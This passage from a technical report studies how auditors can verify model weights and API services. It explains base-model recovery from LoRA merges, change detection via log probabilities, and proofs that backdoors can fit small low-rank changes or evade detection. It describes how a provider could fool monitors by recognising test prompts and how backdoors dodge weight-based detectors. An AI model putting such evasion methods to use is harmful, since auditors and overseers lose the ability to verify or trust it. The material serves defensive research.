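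The method fails when the rank is too high for the number of models. With five image classifiers, the error was −15.6 at rank 8 but −4.8 at rank 32, no better than simple averaging. The search probably got stuck, since the models still supplied enough information, with 2.9 million numbers per matrix to determine about 830,000 unknowns. The method also assumes that all the models share a base, but an auditor can check this first, because the difference between two merged models with the same base has a rank no higher than the sum of their adapters' ranks. When Horwitz and colleagues mixed in an adapter for an older version of Stable Diffusion, its difference from every other model had full rank.

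This method doesn't work for full fine-tuning, and rounding the merged weights to 16 bits could also cause problems, because the changes would no longer have low rank. The researchers probably merged the adapters at higher precision, since the errors they report are much smaller than 16-bit rounding would leave. But rounding could also make recovery easier by leaving most weights unchanged. The adapter that Sandha and colleagues measured changed only 2.6% of the stored weights in the matrices it modified. With five such models, the value that most of them share for a given weight would nearly always be the original one.

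An auditor can use a recovered base in place of a missing reference, but the estimate of W will include any change that all the models share. If a developer put the same backdoor into every adapter, the initial average would contain it in full and neither step would remove it. The backdoor would then be missing from every weight difference the auditor calculated.

The same method can expose a base model that a company withholds because it answers dangerous requests. If the company publishes several LoRA fine-tunes of that model with safety training, outsiders could use them to rebuild the original, and the company couldn't recall the published models. In 2024, Horwitz and colleagues knew of no defence, but they also knew of no major model family released this way. As a precaution, the company could do the safety training once and build every published version on the result. The method should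 then recover only the safety-trained model.

### Monitoring a model through its API

An API (application programming interface) lets other people's software send prompts to a model that runs on the provider's computers. A cooperative provider could commit to the hidden weights and prove statements about them, but outsiders can also monitor the model through the API without the provider's help.

A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest ones. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, used these to detect changes. They sent the prompt "x", requested one token, and recorded the log probabilities of the top 5 to 20 candidates. These vary slightly even between identical requests, because the hardware and other users' requests affect the calculation. The test therefore compares averages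 over ten requests from each of two periods. If token i has an average log probability of aᵢ in one period and bᵢ in the other, the score for k tokens is

$$S = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \lvert a_i - b_i \rvert$$

To check whether S is unusually large, the auditor repeatedly splits the 20 responses into two random groups and counts how often the groups differ by at least S.

Chauvin and colleagues built the TinyChange benchmark to measure how small a change such tests can detect. It contains 290 variants of five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. Some variants had 1 to 512 steps of full or LoRA fine-tuning, with one conversation per step. Others had random noise added to the weights or some weights removed. The table compares log-probability tracking with two methods that use only the text of the answers.

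| Method | AUROC | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparing 50-token answers to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

Log-probability tracking could detect a single step of full fine-tuning, or the removal of one in every 1,024 weights. LoRA fine-tuning was harder to detect with every method. In the smallest model, one LoRA step moved the weights about 1/3,000 as far as one step of full fine-tuning, and it took 256 LoRA steps to move them the same distance as that one full step.

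The auditor sets the false-alarm rate by choosing a cutoff, and frequent testing requires a strict one. At a rate of 1%, hourly tests would raise about 88 false alarms a year for each model. When Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 live endpoints (models as served by particular providers) for over four months, they flagged a change only when the score was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. They couldn't calculate an error rate for these because the providers they contacted either didn't reply or wouldn't give details.

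Only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, returned log probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found a way to manage without them, using prompts for which two answers are almost tied. The temperature setting T controls how random the model's choices are. If the scores of the top two tokens differ by δ, and other tokens are far behind, the model picks the leading one with probability

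$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\delta/T}}$$

At a temperature of 0.01, two tokens with tied logits each have a 50% chance of being chosen, but if one leads by 0.05, its chance rises to 99.3%. A tiny change in the weights can therefore turn a mixture of two answers into a single repeated answer. To find prompts that produce near-ties, the auditor sends many short ones three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that get different answers. On TinyChange variants of nine models, this method reached an AUROC of 0.90 at a cost of $2.20 a year. For a single step of fine-tuning, the AUROC was 0.87. The method also flagged 8 of 53 live endpoints over 23 days. In one case, the provider's public changelog confirmed that it had replaced a 7-billion-weight Mistral model with a different 14-billion-weight one.

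Both methods detect that something changed, but not what. New graphics processors, different software or an edited system prompt (the provider's standing instructions to the model) can all shift the output while the weights stay the same. Monitoring compares the model only with its own past behaviour, so it can't detect a backdoor that was there from the start. An auditor with a trusted copy of the weights could compare the service with that copy instead. But *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that honest providers also choose their own temperatures, system prompts and software, usually without documenting them, so a mismatch with one reference set-up doesn't prove that the provider swapped the model.

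A dishonest provider might substitute a cheaper model for only some requests. If it did so for a random 5% of them, ten monitoring prompts would all reach the original model about 60% of the time. The provider could also recognise the monitoring prompts and send only those to the original model. Longer and more varied prompts would be harder to recognise but would cost more.

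## Can a harmful change hide inside a small, low-rank weight difference?

Even if an auditor has the right base model and can confirm that a change to it is small and low-rank, the change could still be harmful. Shang and Chen, who designed proofs that a change stays within such limits, give the example of a customer who allows a fine-tuning service to make only changes of rank 4 or less. The service plants a backdoor that needs a change of rank 20, and the proof exposes it. A backdoor that fit within rank 4 would pass. The limit's value therefore depends on whether harmful changes need a higher rank than harmless ones.

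### A rank-1 change can act as a switch

Any rank-1 weight difference is a column of numbers, u, multiplied by a row of numbers, v. For an input *a*, it changes the layer's output by

$$\Delta W a = u v^\top a = (v \cdot a)\, u$$

The change adds v·*a* times u to the output, where v·*a* measures how far the input *a* points along v. It adds nothing when the input is perpendicular to v, and a lot when the input is long and points the same way as v.

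In a layer of width 4,096, the inputs at right angles to v fill 4,095 of the 4,096 dimensions. A random input is rarely at exactly right angles to v, but its effect is typically only 1/64 that of an equally long input along v. Later layers can sharpen this contrast using functions that cut small values to zero or close to it. If a trigger phrase produces an input along v and ordinary text doesn't, the rank-1 change works as a conditional switch.

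Low rank even makes this kind of switch easier to build. A full-rank change to a square matrix alters the layer's output for every non-zero input. In a layer with 4,096 input dimensions, a rank-4 change leaves the output unchanged for every input in a 4,092-dimensional subspace, so ordinary tests are more likely to miss the change.

### What a limit on size guarantees

The largest singular value of ΔW, written σ₁, limits how far the change can move one layer's output:

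$$\lVert \Delta W a \rVert \le \sigma_1 \lVert a \rVert$$

If σ₁ is 0.05 and the input has length 64, the output moves by at most 3.2. Limiting the Frobenius norm gives the same guarantee, because that norm is never smaller than σ₁.

The altered output then passes through the remaining layers, which may enlarge the difference. A function has a *Lipschitz bound* of K if it never increases the distance between two inputs by more than a factor of K. For a chain of layers, these bounds multiply. A shift of 3.2 can grow to about 61 if each of 31 later layers can increase a difference by 10%, and to about 7 billion if each can double it.

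*Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) derives such a bound from the width of the layers, N, and the largest weight allowed in them, B. The bound is BN for each layer, and therefore (BN)³² for a stack of 32 layers. If the width is 4096 and no weight is above 0.02, the bound for the stack is about 10⁶¹.

Direct measurements of the layers don't solve the problem. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, trained language models while limiting the singular values of their weight matrices. A model with 145 million weights and a Lipschitz bound below 10 predicted 21% of the tokens in internet text correctly. To match an ordinary model's 39.4%, they had to let the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴. Yet the largest activation they saw in that model across 393,000 tokens was only 160.

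These bounds concern changes to a model's input. Newhouse and colleagues point out that changes to the weights are closely related, because the effect of altering an early layer depends on how sensitive the later layers are to their inputs. An auditor can't assume that inputs will be typical, since an attacker may choose the worst one. But a huge bound means only that this calculation can't rule out a harmful small change, not that one exists.

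For small networks, developers can make the guarantee much tighter. Newhouse and colleagues trained an image classifier with a bound of 15.2 that was as accurate (45%) as an ordinary one with a bound of 7,619. But for a language model, even a tight bound on the final scores would not limit how much the text can change. If one token scores 0.01 higher than another, a shift of 0.02 can reverse their order, and everything the model writes afterwards may be different.

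### Do harmful changes need more rank or size?

Shang and Chen claim that backdoors typically need larger, higher-rank or denser changes. They base this on studies in which planting a backdoor or removing safety training took coordinated changes across several layers, or large changes in particular directions. The claim may be true of the attacks in those studies, but other experiments show that harmful changes don't need any of these properties.

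Some evidence comes from *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts to behave badly in unrelated situations. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a study of how robust the effect is, uses an earlier set-up that produces it by training a single rank-1 adapter for a 14-billion-weight model on examples of risky financial advice. The set-up multiplies the adapter's effect by 256, so the change isn't necessarily small despite its low rank. A limit on the norm might exclude some such changes that a limit on rank would allow.

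*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) trained models to misbehave and then trained them to behave well again, using rank-32 adapters with the same settings both times. Each repair started by merging the harmful adapter into the base model and attaching a new one. The weight difference from the original base therefore has rank at most 32 for the misaligned model, but can have rank up to 64 for the repaired one. A policy that only accepts differences of rank 32 or less would accept the misaligned model and probably reject the repaired one.

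Backdoors can also have low rank. The code-triggered fine-tunes that Goel and colleagues made had a rank of 1. In *SpecGuard*, Wen, Salem and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in models with up to 32 billion weights, mostly by training ordinary LoRA adapters. Their triggers included a word, a sentence structure, a context such as a date, and text in the system prompt.

A limit on the size of a weight change has a similar weakness. Lelle's backdoors made the changes to a small model less than 3% larger, while Shang and Chen would allow changes with two to three times the norm of an honest one.

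Requiring very few adjustable numbers wouldn't rule out harmful changes either. Morris and colleagues used their 13 numbers to teach a useful skill, but the format doesn't limit developers to useful skills. A limit on rank or norm also couldn't have separated Altaf's useful update from the damaging version with random directions, because the two had the same singular values.

### Why small changes affect unrelated behaviour

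A small change can also cause unintended harm. *Local Edits, Global Spillover* (Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) studies *fine-tuning spillover*, in which training on a few examples changes a model's answers to unrelated inputs. In one case it cites, training a model to use archaic names for birds made it adopt a 19th-century persona on other subjects.

Keeping the weights close to their old values doesn't stop a change meant for one input from affecting others. Suppose a model multiplies each of its two inputs by a weight and adds the results. To raise the output for (1, 0) by 1, gradient descent raises the first weight by 1, which also raises the output for (0.6, 0.8) by 0.6. If all the inputs were ten times as large, raising the first weight by only 0.1 would give the same increase for (10, 0), but the output for (6, 8) would still rise by 0.6.

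In a larger model, each example has a gradient, which lists how much each weight affects the model's output for that example. Training on a few examples moves the weights mainly in directions built from those examples' gradients. If other inputs have gradients that overlap with these directions, their outputs change too. Awasthi and colleagues prove a lower bound on the average squared change for these other inputs:

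$$\text{spillover} \ge c \left(\frac{\gamma\, r}{\sigma}\right)^2$$

Here r is the model's total error on the training examples before fine-tuning, and σ is the greatest sensitivity of its outputs on those examples to a change in the weights. The overlap γ is how strongly its outputs on the other inputs respond to movement in the training direction that affects them least, and c is a constant. In the example with larger inputs, r is 1, σ is 10 and γ is 6, so the squared term is 0.36, the square of the 0.6 change.

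The formula doesn't include the distance the weights move, so penalising movement may fail to reduce spillover, because it may not change which directions training uses. However, the theorem assumes that gradient descent minimises a squared error on a few examples, and that the weights stay close enough to their starting point for the gradients to remain nearly constant. The guarantee weakens as the number of examples grows, because it depends on the weakest training direction. Awasthi and colleagues tested the theorem on linear and simple non-linear models, and found that spillover followed the overlap rather than the similarity between inputs. The theorem is a plausible explanation of what happens in language models, but this has not yet been proven.

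The theorem also doesn't establish whether the spillover is harmful. Some spillover is useful to an auditor, because it means careless training leaves traces on ordinary inputs. A developer who wants to hide a change aims to keep overlap with the auditor's test inputs low.

### Backdoors with proofs of undetectability

Some backdoors have been mathematically proven undetectable, but only under particular assumptions. Most of these proofs compare a backdoored model with an honest model trained from scratch, so someone who also has a trusted base model may still be able to detect the backdoor.

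In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved two kinds of result. The first applies to any classifier and assumes that secure digital signatures exist. The backdoor activates only when the input contains a valid signature, which takes a secret key to produce. Even an auditor who can run both the original and backdoored models can't feasibly find an input on which they differ, so having a trusted base model doesn't help with testing.

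Reading the weights may reveal the backdoor, because Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide the part of the network that checks signatures. A policy that requires the same architecture as the base model would exclude this added part as they describe it. Their theorem doesn't show whether a signature check could fit inside a small, low-rank change to existing matrices. Further training may not remove the backdoor, since they show how to rewrite any network so that gradient descent leaves it unchanged.

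Their second result holds even against an auditor who reads all the weights and the training data. It covers models that learn from *random features*, in which the developer fills the first layer with random numbers and trains only the output weights. The developer plants the backdoor by tampering only with those numbers. One version uses cosine functions and relies on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Another covers networks with one hidden layer of a more common type and relies on the difficulty of finding a faint pattern in random data, a problem known as *sparse PCA*.

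An auditor with a trusted base model can block this attack by requiring the random layer to stay the same. If the developer drew a new random layer, its difference from the old one would almost certainly have full rank and be larger than the layer, so it would fail any reasonable limit on rank or size. For models trained from scratch, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the verifier supply the random numbers, or that several servers generate them jointly. None of this helps if the base model already contains the backdoor, because the backdoor is then in both models and doesn't appear in their difference.

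#### Obfuscated networks

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extended undetectable backdoors to networks trained in any way. Its theorem assumes that honest developers obfuscate their models before release, for example to protect trade secrets. They use *indistinguishability obfuscation*, which rewrites programs so that nobody can feasibly tell which of two equally large programs with the same behaviour was the original. The theorem also requires functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse and, for language models, a way to hide a secret message in an ordinary-looking prompt.

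Obfuscation here means converting the entire network into a logic circuit, scrambling the circuit and turning it back into a network. The result has no matrices that correspond to those of the base model, so it would fail any limit on the rank or size of the weight difference. An obfuscated model without a backdoor would fail too, but a regulator could refuse to accept obfuscated models. If the regulator did accept them, running the model alongside its base wouldn't expose the backdoor, because activating it takes a secret key. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical, and this kind of obfuscation is still far too inefficient for practical use.

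#### Deep networks with a random first layer

The proofs above all assume that the auditor has limited computing power. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, July 2026) removes this assumption for some deep networks. Its theorem requires the first layer to be a random matrix that has fewer outputs than inputs and never changes during training. The later layers must neither stretch nor shrink distances too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a fixed range. Current language models don't have such a first layer, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

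The backdoor lets its owner turn any input into a different one that the model treats as almost identical. In a system that compares images, this could produce a false match. Under standard assumptions about lattice problems, nobody else can feasibly find even one pair of inputs that match so closely. But in the cosine version of the earlier random-feature backdoor, Bogdanov and colleagues note, someone without the key can outperform the backdoor's owner.

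If a network's first layer compresses n inputs into m outputs, even a detector with unlimited computing power can beat guessing by at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For a million inputs and 100 outputs, that is about 1%. The demonstration network compresses 784 inputs into 256 outputs, which gives 57%, so the formula provides little assurance at that size. Bogdanov and colleagues leave exact figures for particular networks to future work.

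The theorem compares two ways of training from scratch that differ only in how the developer samples the random first layer. Honest training never changes this layer, so an auditor with a trusted base model should find it unchanged. A proof that the layer is unchanged would rule out the backdoor.

A limit on the rank or size of a weight change would not rule out a backdoor. The backdoored layer is an ordinary random matrix except in one secret direction, so a rank-1 change can turn an honest layer into a backdoored one. The change alters only one of n directions, so its norm is about 1/√n of the layer's norm, or 3.6% for the demonstration network. An auditor with both matrices could find the change by subtracting them, and the change's input direction would reveal the secret key. But an auditor who received only a zero-knowledge proof that the change has rank at most 4 would accept the model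 and learn nothing about the backdoor.

#### Pre-trained image classifiers

In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) study the case closest to that of an auditor who has the base model. They compare two altered versions of a trained image classifier, one with only random noise in some of its weights and the other with similar noise and a backdoor. They prove that telling the two apart is at least as hard as sparse PCA, so subtracting the original weights doesn't solve the problem of detecting the backdoor.

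The auditor could still ask why the developer added noise. The noise isn't low-rank, so a strict rank limit would probably exclude this construction, but a size limit might not. The backdoored classifiers were also 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points less accurate than the originals, and an auditor who tested both might notice the larger losses. Three existing detectors did only slightly better than guessing.

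*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes backdoors that use directions a modern network has already learned. The claim that these backdoors are undetectable is a conjecture and has not been proved.

An adaptive developer can defeat current weight-based detectors, including tests based on rank and singular values, without relying on any of these proofs.

### Do limits still make an attack harder?

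Limiting the rank of a weight change can make a model more resistant to backdoors without making them impossible. *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (2025) trained adapters of rank 4 to 512 on poisoned data. Performance on clean data stayed stable, but adapters with higher ranks were less resistant to backdoors. However, low rank made models more vulnerable to poisoned data meant to lower their overall performance. These results are most relevant to an honest developer whose training data somebody else has poisoned. A developer who controls the whole training process could keep searching until they find a backdoor that fits the limit.

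A rank limit also helps an auditor who can see the weights. If the change to a matrix has rank 8, it can affect the output only through eight input directions, so the auditor can monitor all of them and not miss a trigger in a weaker one. For the 224 large matrices of a LLaMA-style model, that makes 1,792 directions, not many more than the 1,280 that Zhong and Raghunathan monitored. But legitimate fine-tuning works through the same directions, so activity along them isn't suspicious in itself.

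The best evidence that an extra check raises the cost of an attack comes from monitoring outputs. Many services speed up a large model with *speculative decoding*, in which a small draft model proposes tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. Wen and colleagues use the acceptance rate as an alarm. When a trigger activates a backdoor, the large model usually starts to reject more of the proposals from a clean draft model. They prove that

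$$\text{drop in acceptance rate} \ge s\delta - 2m$$

Here s is the backdoor's success rate, δ is how far a successful attack shifts the next-token probabilities, and m is the normal mismatch between the two models. Both δ and m range from 0 to 1. With s = 0.9, δ = 0.8 and m = 0.1, the acceptance rate must fall by at least 52 percentage points. To keep the drop below 10 points with the same δ and m, the attacker would have to keep the success rate below 38%.

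Wen and colleagues also tested an attacker who trained the backdoor to avoid the alarm, and the results supported this trade-off. But if the normal mismatch m is 0.4 instead of 0.1, the formula gives a negative number for the original attack, so it guarantees nothing. The proof also assumes that the draft model doesn't have the backdoor, and that the model behaves roughly normally when the trigger fails to activate it. A backdoor that causes harm by changing only a few tokens in a long answer may barely affect the average acceptance rate.

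Goldwasser and colleagues analyse another defence, which doesn't require finding the backdoor. It averages a model's answers over many noisy copies of the same input. If the noise is much larger than the alteration that activates the backdoor, that alteration barely changes the averaged answer. But more noise also makes the model less accurate, and an attacker who knows the noise level can design a backdoor that responds to larger alterations. Choudhary and colleagues instead trained their backdoored classifiers further, which reduced the attack's success in some cases but was too inconsistent to rely on.
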